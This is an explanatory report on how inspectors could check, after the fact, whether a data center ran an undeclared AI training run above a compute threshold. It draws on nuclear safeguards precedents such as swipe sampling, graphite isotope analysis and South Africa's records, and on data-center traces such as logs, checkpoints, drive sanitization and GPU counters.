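# The lack of lasting physical traces from past AI training runs, and what inspections can prove

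## What counts as evidence of a past training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialized chips work together for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the numbers that make up the model (its weights). Some governments have attached legal duties to the largest runs, and researchers have proposed treaties that would limit them. Such rules need verification, a way for outsiders to check whether a party has complied. Much of the research assumes that monitoring starts before the run does. Retrospective verification means establishing what happened before anyone was monitoring.

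*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Suppose that agreement is in force, and an inspector visits a data center suspected of having trained an undeclared model eight months ago. The chips are busy, and the operator says they were answering customers' queries eight months ago, just as they are now. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for these roles. The operator is the prover, who has to show compliance and may be lying, and the inspector is the verifier. A nuclear inspector could swipe the walls for dust and perhaps find particles from work that ended years before. Whether the AI inspector has anything comparable depends on what a training run does to the machines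 it uses.

### What a run does, and what it leaves

A training run repeats nearly the same step many times. In each step, the chips read a batch of data from storage, use the current weights to make predictions, measure the error, calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjust the weights to reduce it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on training, puts the number of these updates at thousands to millions. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights in its own fast memory, and the chips exchange results over a dense network at every step. Running a finished model to produce outputs, called inference, needs far less traffic between chips. The cluster uses a lot of electricity during training and turns nearly all of it into heat.

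Chip memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the next job writes over them. Training software therefore regularly saves checkpoints, so that a fault in the sixth week doesn't destroy six weeks of work. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer state (the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to resume). Developers normally also keep the code, the settings, the data, and logs that show how the error fell and which chips each job used.

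When a training run ends, the chips go to the next user and the heat is gone within hours. Most of what persists is files, which the operator can keep, move or erase. The finished model is also a file, and a fairly small one. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Shavit warns that once a model exists, its weights can be copied from machine to machine without anyone detecting it.

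### Rules that count operations

Inspectors can't look for evidence of a prohibited training run until "prohibited" is defined. The usual definition is a compute threshold, a limit on the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither rule banned runs above its threshold. Daley's imagined treaty would go further by making an undeclared run above the threshold a violation in itself.

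Lawmakers like compute as a measure for practical reasons. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), it tracks a model's performance reasonably well, training requires it, and developers can estimate it before they start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute used in frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. At that pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than its drafters had in mind. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with about 10^25 FLOP, which is the European threshold.

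*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also lists compute as "verifiable after training", and here some caution is in order. The claim holds for a developer who has kept honest records and opens them. For the suspicious inspector it runs together two different quantities. Her count of the chips in the building gives her a rate, the number of operations that the site could perform each second. The threshold concerns a total, and to get from the rate to the total she needs to know how long the chips worked on one model. (Dividing the threshold by what one chip does in an hour turns the rule into a number of chip-hours, which at least makes the comparison possible.)

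Inspecting the machines also doesn't help enforce rules about what a model learned. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. His scheme is meant to support rules on training data, methods and benchmark scores as well as total compute, and a verifier could not determine any of these by inspecting the racks.

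### Four kinds of trace

A trace is anything a training run leaves behind that an inspector could find later. Sorting traces by location is useful because location largely determines who can remove them.

Physical traces in the chips and the building include wear on components, the cabling, and the size of the power supply and cooling. Digital traces are the checkpoints, logs, code and data on the site's storage or in its backups. The model itself is also a trace. Its weights may be in use far from the site, and its behavior may give some clue to how its developer made it. Other people and companies also hold evidence, such as the electricity company's meter readings, the chip supplier's invoices and former employees' memories.

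Computation leaves some traces, but few are lasting, specific to training and beyond the operator's control. An operator cannot avoid producing heat during a run, but the heat does not last. A log of the run would be highly specific, but the operator can delete or alter it. An old electricity bill lasts and is kept in someone else's files, but it shows only heavy power use, which could also come from chips answering queries.

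Arms control has faced the problem of specificity before. In 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington asked for seven, and that the treaty the two sides eventually signed did not cover underground tests. The country that ran a test could not erase its seismic signal, but the signal was ambiguous, so the two governments haggled over how much doubt to accept.

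Past AI training runs leave few lasting physical traces, but it would be wrong to conclude that they leave none. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says that "Software leaves nothing to weigh or count", but also that computing resources have a measurable footprint that monitors could track. Both statements can be true, because the footprint is easiest to measure while the computation is running. Afterwards, inspectors depend on whatever records were kept, or on a copy of the model that got out.

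### Could it have, is it now, did it

Much of the confusion about AI inspections comes from treating three questions as one.

An inspection can establish quite well whether a site had the capacity for a training run. Inspectors can catalog chip identifiers and compare them with the declared inventory, check the network, and examine the power supply; Wasil and colleagues include most of this in their list of what a data center inspection would cover. They add that energy use measurements can be converted into a rough estimate of FLOP, which may be accurate enough only for large violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If every chip in the building, running at full capacity for the whole period, would have fallen short of the threshold, then the building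 did not train the model by itself. Finding enough capacity is much weaker evidence, since any large AI data center would have it. Inspectors see only the current inventory, and chips may have come or gone in eight months, so even a finding of too little capacity depends on delivery records or something like them.

The question "Is it now?" concerns the workload at the time of the visit. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), one of several recent projects on this question, uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200, a data-center chip, draws as it computes. Identifying the workload is difficult even with good access. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that data on hardware usage does not reliably reveal the type of workload even where nobody is hiding anything. The distinction between training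 and inference is also blurring. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, a large fraction of the computation is inference, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out, so part of a training run can look like ordinary service to customers. Better sensors may well overcome these difficulties, but a sensor fitted today would not help with a run that ended eight months ago, because it has no readings from before today.

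Wasil and colleagues note that data center inspections would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorized training runs. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. By examining a large enough random sample of chips, inspectors could determine with high probability whether the owner had carried out a forbidden run in the past few months, provided that the logging was already in place when the run began. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold by 2023, many without the security features his scheme requires, and that some of them may be impossible to retrofit or even to locate.

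Strong evidence that a data center could have carried out a training run does not show that it did. Harack and colleagues explain that this is because computation is fungible and general-purpose hardware has many uses. A satellite image can show the scale of a data center, and other sources may identify its hardware, but none of this shows what the hardware computed.

### Correct and complete

Inspectors also need a distinction from nuclear safeguards, between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, considers a declaration correct if the declared material is where it should be and none has been diverted, and complete if the state has no undeclared material. Baker and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. A verifier must establish that the declared uses of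 large-scale compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, are accurate and obey the rules. The verifier must also establish that there are no undeclared uses, either of known clusters or of undisclosed ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever check is weakest, so the whole system is only about as reliable as that check.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes writers on AI for drifting between two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA works inside states and aims at timely detection, so that others learn of a diversion of material before it becomes a weapon. Arms control verification works between rivals, who check each other's conduct against a protocol they have negotiated. Daley's treaty belongs to the second kind but takes its vocabulary from the first. The mismatch matters most for timing. A verifier who arrives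 eight months after the run is too late to prevent the model, and is instead trying to establish whether the other side broke the agreement.

An operator's declaration is easier to check for correctness than for completeness. If the operator declares that a block of chips served customers in a given week, the inspector can ask for the customer records and see whether they match. Completeness covers every chip-hour in the period, including those the operator did not mention. Even nuclear inspectors, who have decades of practice and physical material to measure, often cannot confirm it. In 2024, 137 states had in force both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could reach that conclusion only about the declared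 material, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

An inspector looking for evidence of a past training run will find no checkpoints or logs if the site never trained the model, or if the operator trained it and then thoroughly erased them. A search that finds nothing therefore does little to distinguish the two cases, however long it lasts.

The best way around this is to account for all the other computing instead of looking for the forbidden run. Compute is finite, and Harack and colleagues point out that the more of it the verifier can match to acceptable activities, the smaller any hidden activity must be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a single site. Verified claims about all or nearly all significant workloads there make it possible to claim that no significant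 forbidden one took place. However, accounting for nearly all workloads may not be enough. At a site that could have reached the threshold ten times over in the period, an unexplained tenth of the chip-hours is enough for one prohibited run.

The accounting also has to rest on evidence that the operator could not have fabricated shortly before the inspection. For example, the operator can hand over commitments, which are short cryptographic fingerprints of its data, while the work is going on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design in which the verifier captures, fingerprints and timestamps all traffic in and out of the data center, and the operator later shows that its declared workloads match. Without such records, an inspector has to reconstruct months of activity from what the operator chose to keep and what outsiders happen to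 hold.

Even if a visit completely cleared the suspected data center, the run could have taken place somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that detection is reliable only for facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of computing capacity), if nobody is trying to hide them. With active concealment, it cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

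No treaty body is collecting such records for the runs now under way. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). If the two governments later adopt a rule that covers this year's runs, inspectors will start with the evidence that operators and third parties kept for their own reasons.

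## What nuclear inspectors can learn about past activity

Nuclear inspectors also arrive late, often at a site whose operator has had years to prepare for them. They can still look for particles that work with uranium and plutonium scatters over nearby surfaces. The mix of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass) in each particle depends on what the operator did to the material. Inspectors have exposed undeclared work this way more than a decade after it ended. Working out how much material a state produced is much harder, and some methods for doing it have never been used outside the laboratory.

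### How a swipe sample works

The technique began at a bombed nuclear facility in Iraq in the 1990s, where inspectors could not take their usual samples. They wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels instead, and the towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. In 1996 the agency added environmental sampling to its regular safeguards, collecting dust, swipes, soil or air to find such residues.

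Much of the procedure guards against contamination. In *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, Wagman describes how inspectors work in pairs, with one handling the swipes and the other the equipment. They swipe their own clothing first so that the laboratory can recognize particles they brought with them. One inspector then wipes a surface with a ten-centimeter square of cotton, which can collect millions of dust particles, and seals the cotton in a bag. At the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, staff replace the label with a code so that analysts do not know which country the sample came from. After a radioactivity screening, at least two laboratories examine the sample independently.

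Technicians can analyze the whole swipe or single particles. For bulk analysis, according to the IAEA's handbook of safeguards techniques, they burn the cloth at 600°C for four hours, dissolve the ash in acid and separate out the uranium or plutonium. They add a known quantity of an isotope that the sample would otherwise barely contain, such as uranium-233. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass and counts them, then compares the sample with the added isotope to determine the amount on the cloth. Wagman writes that each sample takes three to four weeks and that the method can detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

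Bulk analysis measures the average enrichment of a sample, which can hide a few highly enriched particles. Suppose a swipe holds 99 particles of natural uranium, which is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size at the 93 percent typical of weapons. The average is about 1.6 percent, which looks like weakly enriched material of no military interest. Particle analysis can detect the one highly enriched particle. In the most common version, the analyst fires a beam of oxygen ions at individual particles and counts the uranium ions that fly off. By the handbook's estimate, one session can cover several thousand particles. A particle a thousandth of a millimeter across is enough to measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 to within 1 to 5 percent.

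### Why isotope ratios identify a process

Isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so mining, refining and most other industrial processes leave their proportions almost unchanged. Enrichment and reactor irradiation change those proportions in different ways.

The IAEA handbook gives the example of a particle of natural uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimeter across, which contains about ten billion uranium atoms. Some 72 million of them are uranium-235, and practically none are uranium-236. After a short time in a reactor, the particle contains 64 million atoms of uranium-235, 1.2 million of uranium-236 and 5.5 million of plutonium-239. An analyst who finds uranium-236 therefore knows, without relying on the operator's account, that at least some of the material has been inside a reactor. If the uranium is instead enriched to 93 percent, the particle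 contains 9.3 billion atoms of uranium-235 and 600 million of uranium-238.

In Iraq, inspectors found uranium so depleted that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method the IAEA had believed nobody still used. That finding, together with further inspections, led Iraq to disclose its enrichment program.

Inspectors can also use isotopes to estimate when the uranium was purified. Uranium-234 decays slowly into thorium-230. Purification removes the thorium, which then builds up again from zero. Uranium-234 has a half-life of about 245,500 years, so roughly 28 atoms in every million decay in ten years. The 93 percent particle holds 100 million atoms of uranium-234 and should therefore contain about 2,820 atoms of thorium-230 ten years after purification. If an analyst counted half as many, the uranium would have been purified about five years earlier.

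The handbook estimates that the ion beam method detects only about one uranium atom in a thousand. At that efficiency, the instrument would register about three thorium atoms from the particle, too few to date it reliably. Dating works better with larger particles or more material.

### North Korea, Syria and Iran

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from some damaged fuel rods. But the swipe samples that inspectors took then pointed to at least three separation campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, according to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013). The swipes showed that the declaration was false one to three years after the plutonium was separated.

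The swipes could not determine how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA's data were compatible with as much as 14 kilograms, enough for two or more bombs, and the actual amount depended on how much fuel the operators had removed from the reactor during a 70-day shutdown in 1989. Inspectors could have tested this by measuring the radioactivity of about 300 of the 8,000 fuel elements. Fuel near the middle of a reactor core undergoes more fission than fuel at the edge, so they could have looked for irregularities in that pattern where fresh elements had gone in. To do that, they needed to know where each element had sat. When North Korea unloaded the core in 1994, its operators worked very fast and apparently scrambled the positions deliberately. The fuel was still radioactive, but inspectors had lost information they needed to interpret the measurements. Hans Blix, then head of the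 IAEA, said that the ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded".

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and expelled the last IAEA inspectors in 2009, leaving the question of the 1989 core unresolved. Christensen and colleagues noted in 2013 that the reactor's graphite still held evidence that could resolve it.

In 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The Syrian government then leveled what remained and denied that the building had been a reactor. In 2024, 17 years after the strike, IAEA inspectors took samples at three related locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained human-processed uranium.

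The particles were strong evidence of undeclared nuclear material, but inspectors needed the cooperation of the government that took over after the fall of Bashar al-Assad to learn what the program had been. In July 2026 that government told the IAEA about a previously undeclared site. Inspectors had to tear down walls there, and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Excavators at Dair Alzour had meanwhile uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA judged consistent with a nuclear reactor, as the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* describes. The agency could then formally establish that the former government had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities. Murphy (2026), reporting for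 Reuters, notes that the agency calls its investigation a "historic breakthrough". But the case had stayed open for well over a decade before the change of government, which is a warning against relying on dust alone.

In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA asked for access to sites that Iran had never declared. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three of them, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. Work at Varamin and Marivan appears to have ended by about 2003, so the particles there had survived for about 17 years. The agency rejected Iran's explanations as not technically credible and complained that Iran had tried to sanitize the locations. In 2025 it concluded that the three sites had been part of a structured, undeclared program that ran until the early 2000s.

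War has since made inspection in Iran harder. In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its Board of Governors that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that were not attacked that June, but that Iran and the agency still had to restore full inspections. The IAEA (2026) reported new military strikes in March 2026, and its director general told the Board in June that the conflict had damaged the safeguards regime. Long-lived particles will remain detectable, but inspectors can find them only if they eventually get access.

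### Reconstructing total production

If a state gives up its nuclear weapons and declares how much plutonium and enriched uranium it ever made, verifiers want to know whether the total is right. That is harder to establish than whether the state did undeclared work. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed checking the total from physical changes in the production plants.

The best-developed method for plutonium applies to reactors that contain graphite, which slows the neutrons and normally stays in place for the reactor's whole life. Even very pure graphite contains traces of boron and titanium. Neutrons destroy boron-10 far faster than boron-11 and turn some titanium-48 into titanium-49, so the ratio between each element's two isotopes shifts steadily while the reactor runs.

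Boron shows how the calculation works. Call the original ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 R₀, which varies little in nature, and today's ratio R. The fluence, Φ, is the number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimeter since the reactor started. The cross-section, σ, measures how readily boron-10 absorbs a neutron. Then, approximately,

R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ), so Φ = ln(R₀/R) / σ.

If the ratio has fallen to half its original value, σΦ is 0.69, and dividing by the known cross-section σ gives the fluence Φ. The neutrons that altered the boron came from the same chain reaction that turned uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. Analysts can therefore use samples from a few hundred points and a model of the reactor to estimate all the plutonium it ever made.

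Christensen and colleagues report that a test at a British reactor achieved an accuracy of 1 to 5 percent. They also note that an operator can defeat measurements of the fuel by swapping it halfway through and adjusting the reactor's power so that the second load looks as expected, whereas the graphite has absorbed neutrons from both loads. However, inspectors have to drill sizable holes in the reactor's core, which requires the owner's full cooperation.

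Whether a 5 percent error is acceptable depends on the size of the program. For a reactor that made 30 kilograms of plutonium, it amounts to 1.5 kilograms, well below the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb. For a program that made ten tonnes, even a 1 percent error is 100 kilograms, about twelve times the IAEA's figure. Inspectors can use the method to refute a grossly false declaration by a large producer, but they could miss a small secret reserve that falls within the error.

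Reprocessing waste may, in theory, offer another source of evidence. In *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) used a computer model to predict the isotope ratios that different reactor histories would leave in the waste, then worked backward from a set of ratios to the most probable history. Of 600 simulated samples, the method assigned one to the wrong type of reactor and could not decide about another. But all the data were synthetic, and the researchers assumed a 10 percent uncertainty in every ratio. Their test of mixed waste combined only two batches, while a real tank may contain many.

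Past production is harder to reconstruct at enrichment plants. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the world has more than 1,000 tonnes of weapon-usable uranium, nearly all of which states produced without safeguards. It cites an uncertainty in past production of plus or minus 120 tonnes, equivalent to about 5,000 weapons. Fetter had suggested comparing uranium-234 with uranium-235 in the plants' waste. Connick and colleagues object that this works only if inspectors have all the waste, the operator has not blended any of it, and the measurements are exceptionally precise.

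An alternative is to look for radiation damage in PTFE (Teflon), which some enrichment plants use for gaskets. Uranium gas emits alpha particles, which penetrate about 0.02 millimeters into the plastic and break its long molecules. The shorter pieces crystallize more readily, so the damaged plastic releases more heat when it solidifies after melting. Most of the alpha particles come from uranium-234, which enrichment concentrates along with uranium-235, so weapon-grade gas does much more damage than gas enriched for reactor fuel.

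Connick and colleagues imitated this damage by firing helium ions from an accelerator at thin PTFE film. From the results, they estimated that after a year's exposure a gram of the plastic would release 20.5 joules of heat if the uranium was enriched to 5 percent, 22.9 joules at 20 percent and 27.3 joules at 90 percent, compared with 18.9 joules for undamaged film. The differences were statistically distinguishable. But a single sample cannot distinguish a small amount of highly enriched uranium from a large amount of low-enriched uranium, because about 280 times as much uranium at 5 percent would cause the same damage as a given amount at 90 percent. Inspectors would therefore need a second gasket from another point in the plant, or some reason to think that nobody could have hidden so much low-enriched material.

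The experiment also produced a check against faking. The researchers cut the film into slices about a thousandth of a millimeter thick and found that the damage stopped near the expected depth. Someone could reproduce the total dose with a different source of radiation, but the pattern of damage through the plastic would be much harder to reproduce. The researchers did not test a gasket from a working enrichment plant, where its manufacture, age and repairs would be unknown. Until somebody does, the method remains a promising proposal for reducing the 120 tonnes.

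### Traces that fade and sites that operators clean

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and plutonium-239 one of 24,110 years, so a delay of two decades hardly reduces the amount of either. Many other products of nuclear work decay quickly. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so only about a billionth of it remains after eight months.

Inspectors checking for underground nuclear tests face such limits. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, they would look for radioactive gases seeping up through the rock, mainly xenon-133 and argon-37. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, and argon-37 has one of 35 days. The treaty therefore requires the team to arrive within six days of a request and limits an inspection to 130 days. Eight months after a test, less than 1 percent of the argon and effectively none of the xenon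 would remain. Inspectors might still find a crater or damaged rock, but they would need the gases to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

Cleaning is less effective than decay at removing evidence, but it does help the operator. Stephan Vogt, then head of the IAEA's sample laboratory, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen in which a speck of dust always remains, however well someone cleans it. The particles found in Iran support his claim. But he was describing a search for any particle at all, and inspectors can conclude less from a few specks than from thousands left by every stage of the process. Demolition, as in Syria, also removes the rooms and equipment that would explain the particles.

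Particles can also arrive from elsewhere. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment in Iran. Iran said the contamination had come with imported parts, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support this for most of the particles. Isotope analysis correctly showed that the uranium was highly enriched, but the agency could determine where it had been enriched only by comparing the particles with samples from the supplier's country.

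### South Africa's operating records

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President de Klerk did not reveal that the weapons had existed until March 1993, and by then his government had destroyed much of the documentation on their design. The IAEA had to judge whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium from a plant that had run for over a decade without safeguards.

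Inspectors had no equivalent of the graphite method, so they relied largely on the plant's operating records, interviews, and measurements of the remaining material. The uranium-235 that entered the plant must equal the amount in the product, plus what remained in the waste, plus losses. With records of the feed and measurements of the waste, inspectors can calculate the largest amount of product the plant could have made and compare it with the declaration.

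Small errors have a large effect on this calculation. At a hypothetical plant with 100 tonnes of waste uranium, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the waste's average uranium-235 content would change the balance by 10 kilograms, two-fifths of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its yardstick for highly enriched uranium. In South Africa, the first calculations left an apparent discrepancy, but after studying the daily records more closely, the agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa had helped by offering inspectors access to any site they asked to see.

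This is the closest nuclear precedent for checking past AI training. The inspectors reconstructed an unmonitored total from capacity, running time and logs that the operator had kept for its own purposes, and the government wanted them to succeed. They could also weigh and sample the uranium that had gone into the plant, because it still existed as product or waste. Chip-hours leave no material to weigh, so AI inspectors would have to rely more on logs.

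### Properties of a useful trace

The nuclear cases suggest that how much a trace can prove depends on five properties. A trace is involuntary if the activity produces it whether or not the operator wants it to, as when a reactor's neutrons alter its graphite. It is irreversible if the operator cannot undo it without destroying the object that carries it. It is durable if it lasts. Xenon from an underground test is irreversible but not durable, because nobody can recall it but it decays within weeks. A trace is specific if it has few innocent explanations, and quantitative if it shows how much activity took place. The swipe samples from North Korea showed that the declaration was false, but left the amount of plutonium anywhere between grams and kilograms.

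| Trace | Involuntary | Irreversible | Durable | Specific | Gives a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium particles on a swipe | Yes | Partly, since cleaning removes many | Yes | For the process, less so for the place | No |
| Isotope ratios in reactor graphite | Yes | Yes, while the graphite remains | Yes | Yes | Yes, to 1 to 5 percent |
| Alpha damage in PTFE gaskets | Yes | Yes, unless the operator replaces them | Yes | With a second sample | In laboratory tests |
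| Xenon from an underground test | Yes | Yes | No | Largely, though reactors also emit it | Roughly at best |
| A plant's operating records | No | No | If the operator keeps them | Yes | Yes |

Graphite provides the best evidence because its isotopes change in proportion to the activity the verifier wants to measure. Running calculations does not change a chip in this way. Operating records can be as specific and quantitative as graphite, but only if the operator kept them honestly. South Africa had a strong reason to open its files because it wanted other governments to believe it had disarmed, whereas a developer that has broken a treaty has a reason to hide its records.

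## What the chips, storage and building retain

Some parts of a data center keep a record of past use, and a few of those records are hard for the operator to alter. An inspector who arrives eight months after the suspected run and works outward from the chips to the chillers needs to know what record remains in each part, how long it lasts, and whether the operator can reset or replace it. She also needs to know whether the record would look any different if the chips had spent those months answering queries.

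### Chip memory

The chips' main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away unless the hardware rewrites it many times a second. When the power goes off, the contents take a little time to fade. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman et al., 2008) reports recovering encryption keys from ordinary computers that had been off for seconds or minutes. In memory chilled to about −50°C, fewer than 1 percent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes without power. This helps an investigator who seizes a running machine, but after eight months the charge is gone.

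Memory that never lost power would be no more useful, because later jobs have overwritten it many times. When the driver, the software that connects a chip to the operating system, starts up with error correction on, it also scrubs the memory, according to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the command administrators use to query its chips. An inspector who examined the memory would learn only about that day's job.

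### Checkpoints and logs

Files are the most informative trace in the building. A checkpoint that includes optimizer state is close to proof that somebody trained the model, because inference doesn't use that state. It is also conspicuously large. Training software commonly stores four bytes for each weight and another eight for the optimizer's two running statistics, so a model with a trillion weights has a checkpoint of about 12 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes for the finished model. The file alone does not show where the training happened, since the operator could have copied it from another site.

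Logs can show the total compute used in a training run more directly than any other trace in the building. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). If the logs record a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the run took about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only the active weights count.

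The operator could edit these files, but the scheduler, which assigns chips to programs, the storage system and the monitoring software each keep independent records. If the operator presents customer-service logs for a week in which the scheduler assigned 8,000 chips to a single job, the operator must explain the contradiction.

How long logs last depends mostly on settings. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, keeps its readings for 15 days by default. The cost of storage would not prevent longer retention. Twenty readings from each of 10,000 chips, taken every ten seconds for eight months, come to about 420 billion readings, which would fit on one drive at two bytes each.

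### What standard erasure achieves

Companies routinely erase drives, usually to stop customers' data or trade secrets from leaving with old equipment. The main American reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in September 2025. It defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort".

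The effort required depends on the sanitization method. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the July draft of the same revision, describes three. Clearing protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface. Purging aims to defeat state-of-the-art laboratory techniques while leaving the drive usable. Destruction aims to defeat them too, but makes the drive unusable. The draft assumes that a nation-state may have such a laboratory, so purging is meant to withstand an inspectorate's laboratory as well. Some drives encrypt everything they store, so their data becomes unreadable once the key is gone.

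Inspectors have better prospects when the operator deleted files without sanitizing the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with a physical capacity of 1,024 gigabytes, only 900 of which the user can address. The drive uses the rest to improve endurance and speed, and user data can end up anywhere in the full 1,024. Deleted material may therefore survive where the operator's ordinary software can't reach it. They also point out that data may pass through several organizations and storage systems during its lifetime. A forgotten backup could therefore be more useful to an inspector than the drives on the site.

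Careful erasure can leave paperwork. The draft repeats a federal security requirement that organizations track, document and verify sanitization, and it includes a sample certificate. An inspector can ask for these certificates. If they show that a thousand drives were sanitized in the week after the suspected run would have ended, she has a date and people to interview, but not proof of a violation, since the operator may have been retiring old storage.

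### Counters on the chip's board

NVIDIA's boards carry a small flash store called the InfoROM, which NVIDIA describes as non-volatile memory for information about the device, including lifetime error counts. These records survive a reboot and stay with the board if the operator moves it to another site. However, the InfoROM does not hold the readings an inspector would most want.

Each chip keeps a running total of the energy it has used, but according to NVIDIA's reference page *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*, the total covers only the time since the driver last reloaded. If the driver had stayed loaded for the whole eight months, an H100 that had used 4,000 kilowatt-hours would have averaged about 690 watts, close to its 700-watt limit, and the operator could not claim that it had been idle. But routine software updates reload the driver. On Linux, the driver also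 unloads whenever no program is using it, unless the administrator has turned on a setting that keeps it loaded. As a result, an honest operator could easily have only a few weeks of energy data.

The board's "black box" keeps a longer-lasting total, the cumulative number of seconds the chip has had its driver loaded, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026). NVIDIA's *Change Log* lists a function for reading this total as a recent addition, in version 595 of its management library. The total sets an upper limit on ordinary use. If a chip's total is 400 hours, it can hardly have spent two months on a training run. A high total is much weaker evidence of use, because the driver can stay loaded while the chip does nothing. The total also has no dates, so an inspector couldn't tell whether a chip accumulated 10,000 hours before, during or after the period in question unless someone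 had written down an earlier reading.

Memory errors leave the most persistent record, one that the operator neither chooses to create nor can easily remove. The hardware detects, counts and often corrects bits that flip by accident. One set of counts resets when the driver restarts. The other persists indefinitely, and NVIDIA does not support clearing it on chips from its 2020 Ampere generation onward. But errors occur by chance, so the count is only a rough guide to how long a chip has run. If chips of a certain type average four errors per year of use, a chip with six could plausibly have run for one year or for two. Averaging over 10,000 chips would remove most of the chance variation, but not systematic differences in temperature, altitude and manufacture. Errors also accumulate during inference as well as training.

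Repairs to a chip's memory also last for the life of the chip, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. The chip can replace deteriorated memory with spare rows up to 512 times. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* says that the driver reports a numbered event when it records a repair in the InfoROM, so an inspector can date the repair if the server's event log survives. These records could expose a false claim about hardware, because a chip that the operator describes as an unused spare should not have a year of driver time and a dozen repaired rows.

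The closest thing to a record of jobs is an optional feature called accounting mode, which stores statistics for each program that used the chip, including its running time, and keeps them after the program ends. Space is limited, so new entries eventually overwrite old ones, and administrators can clear the list. If the list survived, an inspector might find that one program had run for 1,200 hours on each of 8,000 chips, starting and stopping on all of them together. That would suggest a training run but not prove it, because inference services also run for weeks and a large model needs several chips working together to answer a single query.

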